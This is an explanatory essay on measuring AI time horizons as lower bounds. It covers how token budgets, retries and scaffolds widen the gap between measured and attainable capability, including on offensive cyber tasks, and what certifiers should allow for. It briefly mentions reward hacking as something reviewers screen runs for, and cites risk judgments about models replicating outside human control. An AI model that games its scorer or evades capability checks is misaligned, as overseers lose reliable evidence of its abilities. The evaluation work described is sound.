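# Measured AI time horizons as lower bounds, and how large a margin to add for incomplete elicitation

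## What a time horizon measures and what its error bars leave out

A time horizon expresses what an AI model can do as a length of human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports time horizons ranging from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and finds that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

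The number is easy to grasp, which makes it tempting as a limit. A rule could require extra safeguards for any model whose horizon exceeds some number of hours. Deciding whether a model is below that limit is hard because a test result depends partly on the testers. The same model may manage longer tasks with better instructions, better tools or more room to work. Drawing out a model's abilities in this way is called elicitation, and no tester has time to try every form of it. Kwa and colleagues call their results a lower bound. How far the true horizon may exceed that bound, and whether a certifier should allow for the difference, depend first on what the measurement does.

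### From human working time to a horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt timed tasks. The tasks range from picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-card code (eight hours). A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, an average that suits quantities that vary by multiples. When a task has no usable human time, METR uses an estimate.

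Then AI models attempt the same tasks. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, a threshold set at human performance divides the two. The analysts fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

P(success) is the predicted chance that the model completes a task, and t is the time a human takes to complete it. h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. exp is the exponential function and log2 is the base-2 logarithm, so log2 h − log2 t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which only rescales β. The fit uses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Each task from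 a family of n similar tasks gets the weight 1/√n, so that one large family cannot dominate the fit.

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1/2, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Setting P(success) to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × 2^(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that slope and an h of 320 minutes, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 64-minute task, 65% at 160 minutes and 35% at 640 minutes. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure. One of the paper's main authors makes this point in a later METR note on how people misread the measure.

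A model that succeeds half the time overall may also succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon is not how long a model can work unattended.

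### How METR runs a test

A language model only produces text, so to work on a task it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and prompts and feeds the results of each action back to it. Choosing a scaffold is the first real decision in a test, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes where that choice falls among the steps of a test.

METR's staff set up access to the model and get a sense of how it behaves. They then elicit its abilities on a small development set of tasks, where they choose the scaffold and fix spurious failures. The candidates include ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the developers' own coding products, are also candidates. METR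 then runs the model six independent times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with a limit on each run's time and tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Keeping the two sets separate guards against choosing a scaffold that works well on the test tasks but on little else.

Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. They use keyword searches and other language models to flag suspicious runs for people to judge. They also check whether the model had a large enough token budget. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

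METR tests models seriously but spends only a short time looking for ways to improve their performance. For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues spent the most effort on o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, around two to three engineer-weeks each, and ran all the other models with the same scaffolding and at most minor changes. An outside group with a strong motive could easily spend longer on one model than METR did.

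### What the interval covers

In January 2026, for example, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The interval extends about 0.9 doublings below the estimate and 1.2 doublings above it.

The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates sampling uncertainty by resampling the existing data. The program draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, then fits the curve again to the resampled data and records the horizon. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. METR's lower end of 170 minutes therefore means that about 2.5% of the resampled data sets produced a shorter horizon.

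The interval shows how much the estimate might have moved if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind and done fresh runs. More tasks make it narrower. On METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks, 14 of them eight hours or longer, the upper end for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With 228 tasks, 31 of them that long, it fell to 2.3 times.

But every run in the data shares one setup, so resampling the runs can't show how a different scaffold or a larger budget would change the horizon. METR had measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and a budget of 8 million tokens. In February, METR (2026) collected new runs with Claude Code, first at the same budget and then at 32 million tokens. The horizon barely changed. This is evidence about elicitation for this model, but the interval of 170 to 729 minutes doesn't reflect it. A million tasks would shrink the interval almost to a point, but it would still describe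 the horizon of Opus 4.5 under only one scaffold and one budget.

The bootstrap also leaves out other sources of error, such as noise in the human times and the choice of curve, which can make the measured horizon too high. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in the fit lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so January's estimate of 320 minutes is probably somewhat too high.

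The interval does cover error from the choice of tasks, which affects comparisons between models and the trend over time less than it affects any single horizon. Tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's estimate. Kwa and colleagues therefore say they are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any particular model's horizon. But a certifier compares one model's horizon with a limit set in hours, so an error in that horizon directly affects the decision.

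The uncertainty is worse near the top of the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's interval for the next model in the line, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks available, so few remaining tasks could show where its abilities stopped. METR has since marked all measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. The remedy is longer tasks, and METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds some. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Better tasks can fix the sampling problem, but they don't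 help when a scaffold holds the model back.

### In what sense the horizon is a lower bound

A little notation keeps the two problems apart. Let m be a model and e one way of eliciting it: a scaffold, prompts, tools, a token budget and any further training. H(m, e) is the horizon of m under e, meaning the value that an endless supply of similar tasks and runs would give. Now take all the forms of elicitation accessible to the users one is worried about. H* is the largest H(m, e) among them. The elicitation gap, counted in doublings, is

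G = log2 H* − log2 H(m, e)

If the testers' own setup is among the accessible ones, H(m, e) cannot exceed H*, because H* is the maximum over all accessible setups. G is therefore zero or positive by definition.

The published number, though, is an estimate of H(m, e), with an error ε, also in doublings. Its base-2 logarithm is therefore log2 H* − G + ε, so the number is above H* whenever ε is larger than G. If METR had already found the best accessible setup, G would be zero, and an estimate that errs upwards as often as downwards would overshoot H* half the time. Or suppose the gap for Opus 4.5 is half a doubling and the true H(m, e) is 170 minutes, the low end of the interval. H* would then be about 240 minutes, well under the published 320.

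So H(m, e) is strictly a lower bound, but the estimate is only loosely one. Kwa and colleagues hedge roughly where they should when they call their results "a reasonable lower bound" and add that some models may be somewhat more capable than their results show.

A gap is to be expected because a success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't. When a model completes a task without cheating, anyone who rebuilds the setup can expect it to succeed again at least some of the time. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed in that run, with those prompts and tools, and it might have succeeded with a different setup. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by o1 and attributed half of them to premature abandonment, meaning that the model gave up or submitted an answer without checking it. They caution that o1's failures fell on harder tasks than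 those of older models, which may explain part of this. Still, a run that ends early is poor evidence of what the model would have done if something had kept it going.

Some failures have even less to do with ability. When METR ran GPT-5 inside Codex, the model often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In some of the Codex and Claude Code runs, the scoring code rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and METR had to rescore them. Nobody can show by experiment that a model is unable to do a task, because that would require ruling out success in every accessible setup.

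The asymmetry holds for single tasks but is weaker for the time horizon. Opus 4.5's 320-minute figure comes from a curve fitted to its successes and failures on tasks of every length, not from observing it succeed at half of all 320-minute tasks. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Better elicitation that fixed only careless mistakes on short tasks could lower the published horizon in the same way. A certifier who treats the horizon as a lower bound on the model's abilities is therefore relying on the fitted curve as well as the observed runs.

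### What a certifier has to decide

The certifier, who might be a regulator, an auditor or a developer's own safety team, needs to know whether H* lies below the limit, T, because the harm the limit is meant to prevent depends on what people can get out of the model once they have it. The test, however, estimates H(m, e).

METR has long treated the larger quantity, H*, as the target. In its guidelines for eliciting models, METR (2024) aims for a score that reflects the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", partly because the relevant threats may involve a model that somebody has fine-tuned or prompted for the purpose. In the companion protocol for judging dangerous autonomous capabilities, METR (2024) also tries to avoid being overly conservative. An allowance that is too large would fail models that are below the limit.

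The two questions can have different answers even when the setup improves only modestly. If the limit is 16 hours (960 minutes), Opus 4.5 passes on sampling uncertainty alone, because the upper end of its January interval is 729 minutes. But 729 is only 0.4 doublings short of 960. If the true H(m, e) were near that upper end, a setup that lengthened the horizon by a third would bring the model to the limit.

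METR has already used a time horizon to help judge a model's risk. It concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk incremental improvement for two threats, the automation of AI research and models that replicate themselves outside human control. It cited a 50% horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, and also relied on the absence of risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, affordances and training incentives. The additional evidence matters because a horizon range alone does not show what a more determined user could achieve.

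H* depends on how determined and well equipped the user is. An ordinary user has the product as sold, any public scaffolds, and a modest budget. METR's setup may use millions of tokens per attempt, which could cost more than that user will pay. H(m, e) can then exceed H* for ordinary users, in which case the measured horizon is not a lower bound for them. A well-funded group can write its own scaffold, pay for long runs and many attempts, and fine-tune the model where the provider allows it. The developer can do all of this and also train the model further, with full access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The group has every option the ordinary user has, and the developer has every option the group has, so H* can only stay level or rise from one to the next.

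One model can therefore be below T for its customers and above T for the company that built it. Which H* counts depends on the harm. Automated AI research would happen mostly inside the developer, so the relevant H* is the one reachable with the developer's resources. For a cyberattack by outsiders, the well-funded group is the more natural choice, at least until the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Two certifiers with identical data can correctly reach opposite verdicts if they have different users in mind. They would also need to agree on a date, because people keep writing better scaffolds after a model's release, and a scaffold that only a specialist team can build in January may be free to download by summer.

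## How the token budget changes the measured horizon

The token budget takes less skill to change than anything else in a test setup, because raising it takes money but no programming, unlike improving the scaffold. Testers still cap it, partly to control costs and partly to give every model the same allowance. If the cap is too low, the measured horizon is shorter than the one the same model could reach in the same scaffold with more tokens.

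### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

An agent, meaning a model running in a scaffold, uses tokens quickly because it normally re-reads the record of its work before each action. If that record averages 50,000 tokens, a hundred actions use five million. Longer tasks take more actions, so they need a larger budget.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has estimated how fast the need grows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. The cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent attacks a small practice system to retrieve a hidden string. For each task, AISI compared the time a skilled human needs with the fewest tokens any observed agent had used to solve it. The two follow a power law:

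N = c × t^a

The minimum number of tokens a task needs is N = c·t^a, where t is the time the task takes a human and c is a constant. AISI puts the exponent a at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a human twice as long needs twice the tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times the tokens.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise faster than the exponents allow. A working week is 40 times as long as an hour, so an exponent of 1 would turn five million tokens for an hour into 200 million for a week, well short of billions. AISI lists the underlying analysis as forthcoming. Until it appears, the direction of the relationship is safer to use than either set of numbers.

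The exponent could be too high or too low. The runs had token caps, so tasks that no agent could solve within the cap are missing, which makes long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do. But many more agents have solved the short tasks, which gives those tasks more chances of a success that used unusually few tokens.

A token cap lowers the measured horizon by cutting off attempts at long tasks. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and no agent can finish it in under ten million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, every run fails, and those failures count the same in the fitted curve as failures by a model that had no idea what to do. Shorter tasks still get a full attempt, so the lost successes are concentrated among the long tasks, which pulls the horizon down. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert an estimated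 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break cryptographic schemes, shows what kind of work a time cap interrupts. The paper reports results for Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the entire benchmark with two hours per task and with sixteen. The longer budget turned 57 failures into successes. On about 49 of those tasks, the model had already found the weakness in the two-hour run and needed more time only to find a workable method, finish a search, or write and debug the attack. In one case it had derived the solution but had not coded it, and the finished attack ran in seconds. Mythos 5 also failed 386 tasks under both budgets, so the two-hour cap explains only about one in eight of the shorter run's failures.

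### How one long run gives a score at every budget

Testing a model separately at each budget would be expensive. A cheaper way is to run it once with a large budget, note when it solved the task, and work out what a smaller cap would have cut off. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, write this down exactly. Let s be a run's final score, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let κ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. At a budget of B tokens the run counts as

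S(B) = s if κ ≤ B, and 0 otherwise.

A run that solves its task after 12 million tokens counts as a success at a budget of 50 million and a failure at 2.5 million. Averaging these outcomes over all runs at each budget gives a curve of score against budget.

AISI turns such curves into horizons with what it calls a penalised logistic fit to token-censored success rates. It doesn't spell out the procedure, but the terms suggest that, for each budget, it scores the runs as above and fits the same kind of curve METR uses to relate success to task length. The penalty presumably steers the fit away from extreme values. Without one, a model that solves nearly everything would have no clear horizon, because the data would not show where its success falls off.

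Scoring old runs in this way could exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget, because it assumes that the model would have behaved the same under a tight cap. An agent told it has only 2.5 million tokens might plan less, skip some checks and answer sooner. Its true score at the small budget would then be higher than the reconstructed one. *CryptanalysisBench* avoids this problem by using separate runs at each budget. Most of the published curves do not, including one from *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) that measures the budget in dollars. On that curve, DeepSeek v4 Flash solves 76.1% of a set of hard security challenges under a reconstructed cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with the full $2.10.

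### Cyber horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

AISI first reported the effect in March 2026, after it and Irregular, a security company, had each run part of their private cyber tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the limits as 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Each doubling of AISI's budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 to 50 million tokens.

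Even so, AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for the horizons it published in May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons. The low cap keeps models comparable over time, and without it success rates are so high that horizons become "impossible to calculate". AISI acknowledges that the resulting figures understate what the models can do. The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a certifier would be wrong to use these figures as estimates of H*, the horizon reachable with the best accessible setup.

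The later *More compute, more capability* estimates that the 80% horizon at the cyber frontier rises from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rises from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The twentyfold increase in budget therefore lengthens these horizons by about 2.8 and 2.6 doublings, respectively.

The token budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted frontier trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models benefit more from the extra tokens. For example, AISI's February estimate at the smaller budget was a doubling time of 4.7 months, which a 60% steeper trend would shorten to about 2.9 months. An elicitation gap measured on last year's model may therefore underestimate the gap for this year's.

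The estimate of 14 hours is less certain than the rise itself. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. A 14-hour horizon is therefore an extrapolation, and how far it extends depends partly on the penalty in the fit. Human experts had attempted just over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest were expert estimates.

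Results on the six longest tasks are mixed evidence for the mechanism. With the small cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, which is strong evidence that the cap caused its failures on that task. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, so the cap can't have lowered its score on them. Tasks of more than eight hours can therefore take surprisingly few tokens, and the power law may already be shifting with newer models.

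If tokens were the only obstacle, that law would predict even larger gains than AISI found. Twenty times the budget would let models complete tasks 20 times as long with an exponent of 1, and about 70 times as long with an exponent of 0.7. The estimated horizons grew only six- or sevenfold, so factors other than the token cap explain much of these models' difficulty with long tasks.

Larger token budgets also improve performance on attacks with many dependent steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) covers seven models on two simulated networks, one of them The Last Ones. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no observed plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. The results above 10 million tokens rest on few runs, however, with only five each for several models in AISI's plot for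 The Last Ones.

### Did Lyptus measure the budget or a second try?

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, found a large gain from a smaller increase in budget. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its estimate that horizons for offensive cyber tasks have doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The study used 291 tasks and a budget of two million tokens for its main results. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, when Lyptus raised the budget fivefold to ten million tokens, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which is about 1.8 doublings.

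*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, describes the second measurement a little differently, saying that Lyptus re-ran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures at ten million tokens. An unsigned page is weak evidence, but if it is right, part of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

A model that sometimes succeeds at a task will turn some of its failures into successes on any second try. Suppose a run succeeds with probability P at either budget, so that the extra tokens are useless. If each failed run gets one fresh attempt, and the tester keeps all the original successes, the success rate becomes

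1 − (1 − P)²

A success rate of 50% becomes 75%, and the new 50% horizon falls where the success rate used to be 29%. On a curve with a slope β of 0.6, which is typical of METR's data, that point is about 1.5 doublings above the old horizon. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon would rise from 3.1 hours to 8.6 without any contribution from the token budget. With a steeper slope of 1, it would rise to 5.7 hours.

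This is close to a worst case, since it treats every run as an independent coin toss. A second try doesn't help on a task the model always fails, and METR found many such tasks for GPT-5. If Lyptus resumed the old runs instead of starting new ones, there is no such inflation. The true inflation is probably between zero and most of the gain. Retrying the same failures at two million tokens would show how large it is, as would re-running every task at ten million.

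The 10.5 hours might still be a fair estimate of what an attacker can do, because an attacker knows whether they have captured a flag and can try again after a failure. But then the setup is one attempt at two million tokens followed by another at ten million, so the gain comes from both the retry and the larger budget. The figure is also an extrapolation, since the longest task in the benchmarks Lyptus used is 6.8 hours, according to the same summary.

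### Where more tokens bought little

The broadest test outside cybersecurity comes from McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model made ten runs per task in a simple ReAct scaffold, which summarised the older parts of the record once it passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. Half the runs gave feedback on whether each answer was right, and the other half only acknowledged the submission.

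The table shows how much the average score rose between the token budget other testers usually allow and the much larger one in this study. Where the usual budgets span a range, the table uses the highest as the starting point. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
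|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

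TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget rose by little more than a third. Scaled to a tenfold increase in budget, that gain is second only to FrontierMath's. AISI's summary of related results starts from a lower budget and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between one million and ten million tokens. Whether TerminalBench's gains count as large or small depends mostly on the starting budget.

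These are averages over very different models. On FrontierMath, which had only twelve tasks, the spread is almost as large as the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. Even the lower figure overstates the gain for a user without an answer key, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, including one the model later abandoned.

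Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, by contrast, were close to flat as the token budget grew. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. But hardly any of these runs used ten million tokens, because at least 99.5% of them stopped automatically after the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the same total budget across ten shorter runs, instead of one long run, raised the share of questions with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. So the plateau applies to making a single run longer and not necessarily to making fresh attempts, although somebody would have to pick out the good answer. AISI's explanation is that more tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

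The main negative result for time horizons is METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, where raising the budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed the horizon. METR tried the larger budget because the score was still rising as runs approached 8 million tokens. It called the result preliminary and gave no figure, so a modest gain could have gone unreported, but one as large as AISI or Lyptus found is unlikely.

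### Do the results agree once the starting budgets are lined up?

Different starting budgets may partly explain why METR found a smaller gain from extra tokens than Lyptus and AISI did. Lyptus started at 2 million tokens and AISI at 2.5 million, while METR started at 8 million. If most of the gain comes at low budgets, METR would have missed it. The software results of McFadyen and colleagues fit this explanation. Going from 1 to 10 million tokens helped a good deal, while on SWE-Bench Pro going from 16 to 30 million hardly helped.

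The cyber results do not fit it so well. AISI's frontier estimate implies about 0.65 doublings of the horizon for each doubling of the token budget. At that rate, raising the budget from 8 to 32 million tokens would have raised Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to about 13 hours, and METR could not have missed a change of that size. The average rate might hide a curve that flattens after 8 million tokens, but in AISI's results 8% of tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens, which suggests otherwise.

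McFadyen and colleagues also looked at AISI's capture-the-flag results for ten models, including Opus 4.5, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Opus 4.5 apparently stopped improving on the other set of tasks, but this can't be because it was too old a model to use the tokens. The kind of task must matter as well as the starting budget.

One likely difference is whether the model has a reason to continue. In AISI's cyber tests, the model received feedback on whether it had solved the task, so after a failure it could keep searching until the tokens ran out. On METR's tasks, it may have to judge for itself whether the work is good enough. In one run METR describes, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, recognised at the fourth step that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Quadrupling the budget doesn't help if the model has already stopped, though prompting it to keep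 going might make the extra tokens useful. This difference would also explain why very large budgets do help on some software tasks. AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The work would have taken a human engineer weeks.

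Newer models also tend to benefit more from a larger token budget. AISI found that until late 2025, extra budget mostly added cost without improving results, because models lost track of their work and failed to recover from mistakes. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the comparison, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models almost always gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. A budget that was ample for one model may therefore be too small for the next, and METR's negative result for Opus 4.5 is weak evidence about models released a year later.

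### Checking whether the budget was large enough

A certifier who relies on published results often can't find out what the token budget was. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report scores on their seven benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no token limit. Limits on turns and on cost were missing from 57.

The most direct way to check whether the token budget was large enough is to plot the score against the budget and see whether the curve is still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling, which allows a rise of about 0.3 points between half the cap and the full cap. The test is strict because, with 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five runs on each, a single success in that range adds 0.28 points, so two are enough to classify a model as still improving.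 The rule is good at catching a budget that might be too small, but a curve that fails it may have little left to gain.

A curve can flatten for several reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off seemingly because it had reached the limit of its abilities, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. A limit on turns or time can also cause a plateau, regardless of the token budget. If only a few tasks in the suite are long, several late successes on them could lengthen the horizon considerably while barely moving the average score, so the certifier should redraw the curve with the horizon on the vertical axis.

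The share of runs that fail at the token cap is the most a larger cap could add to the success rate, provided the model behaves the same way up to the old cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, when models received feedback on whether their answers were right, 0.3% of all runs used all 30 million tokens, so a larger cap could add at most 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, the figure was 13.2%, so the gain could be much larger. This bound doesn't hold if the agent can see its remaining budget and adjusts its pace, or if it rushes out an answer just before the cap. METR watches for rushed answers, which would show up as a sudden rise near the cap.

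AISI is working on a standard it calls a minimum informative budget, the point at which raising the budget further no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Failures above that budget would count as evidence about the model, while failures below it might only reflect the cap. AISI has not yet published a number, and a single number would probably not work across task lengths and model generations. Tasks near the limit matter most for certification. If the limit is 16 hours, failing a 16-hour task with eight million tokens proves little, because The Last Ones, at an estimated 20 hours, needed a budget of at least 30 million.

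Irregular has proposed a different measure, cost per success: the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets, where almost every attempt fails, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that would fail anyway. AISI recommends finding the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending. That budget may be well below the one at which the model stops solving new tasks. An attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target has good reason to spend more, so a certifier should test larger budgets too.

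Cost per success is more useful for deciding which users can afford a given horizon. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns cost from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At $10 a run, a task that a model solves one time in twenty costs about $200 per success. Testers pay much more because they have to repeat every task several times for every model, while a user with one target pays only for that target. For cyber misuse, nearly anyone with access to the model can therefore afford the 50-million-token horizon, and a certifier who uses the 2.5-million-token figure leaves out elicitation that these users could easily pay for.

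## How scaffolds, prompts and tools change the measured horizon

Extra tokens help only if the scaffold lets the model use them well. A token budget varies only in size, but scaffolds can differ in their tools, their instructions, what the model remembers between actions, and what determines when the work is finished. On one set of puzzle games, changing the scaffold raised a middling score to a nearly perfect one. On METR's tasks, however, the commercial scaffolds from Anthropic and OpenAI did no better than METR's own.

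### What a scaffold adds to a model

The core of a scaffold is the action loop, which lets a model write a draft of a program, run it, read the error message and fix the fault. Without a loop, the model has to get the whole program right in one reply, without running any of it.

Repairing mistakes matters most on long tasks. If a task has k steps, the model gets each step right with probability q, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, then the model completes the task with probability q^k. When q is 0.98, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. If the loop lets it repair half its mistakes, q rises to 0.99 and it has an even chance at about 69 steps. Halving the rate of uncorrected mistakes therefore roughly doubles the 50% horizon, if twice as many steps take a person twice as long. Real mistakes are not independent, though, and a model that has misunderstood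 the task may repeat the same error after every repair.

Tools determine what the model can do at each turn, and even a trivial omission can lower its score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked. When METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it similarly found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed abilities that the agent's setup did not provide. Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, or about 0.36 doublings. Because METR reviewed only failures, this check was always likely to raise the estimate.

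Other tools can let a model solve a problem by a different method. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system that adds coding agents, literature search and reviewers to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system turned the core of a geometric tiling problem into a set of true-or-false conditions and ran a standard solver on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder.

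A plan, usually a to-do list, lets the model keep track of the goal while it works on details. A scaffold can also ask for several candidate actions and have a rater choose among them. If each of three candidates is sound with probability 0.8, and their faults are independent, at least one is sound 99.2% of the time. The rater still has to recognise it, and copies of one model tend to share misconceptions. In Google's system, reviewers caught logical errors that were later corrected, but a flawed proof could also change under review until the reviewers no longer saw the flaw. In other cases, the agents kept revising and rejecting the same work without end.

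Scaffolds also manage the model's memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long task outgrows that limit. If the scaffold drops the oldest part of the record, the model may repeat experiments it has already done. Context compaction instead replaces that part with a summary, which keeps at least the main findings.

Prompts can affect how a model uses its scaffold and tools, for example by telling it to test its work or that no user is there to answer questions. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) compared coding runs of similar length in the same scaffold and programming language. Testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success for all three models. This suggests that a prompt asking for a final test is worthwhile, although a badly stuck model may never have anything to test.

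### ReAct, Triframe, Codex and Claude Code

In ReAct, the model issues one command, reads the output and then chooses the next command. To find out why a program prints wrong totals, for example, it might start by opening a file.

Triframe gathers advice, proposals and ratings before every command and executes only the highest-rated proposal, so a single step takes many calls to the model. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's interface didn't let METR request several proposals at once, so each action used more tokens. METR raised the token budget to 32 million to compensate.

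Codex works in a single sequence, like ReAct, but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but its main agent can start subagents at any point, for instance to search the code for every place that computes a total. Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

Triframe does the most work per action and Codex is close to ReAct, so the commercial scaffolds are not always more complex. The larger difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI tuned their products for their own models, while METR built Triframe for o1-preview and considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

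### METR's February 2026 comparison

METR had already measured horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in the Triframe scaffold. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its new task suite, with their usual token budgets of 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR used existing wrappers for Claude Code and Codex, and added retries for timed-out requests and messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left.

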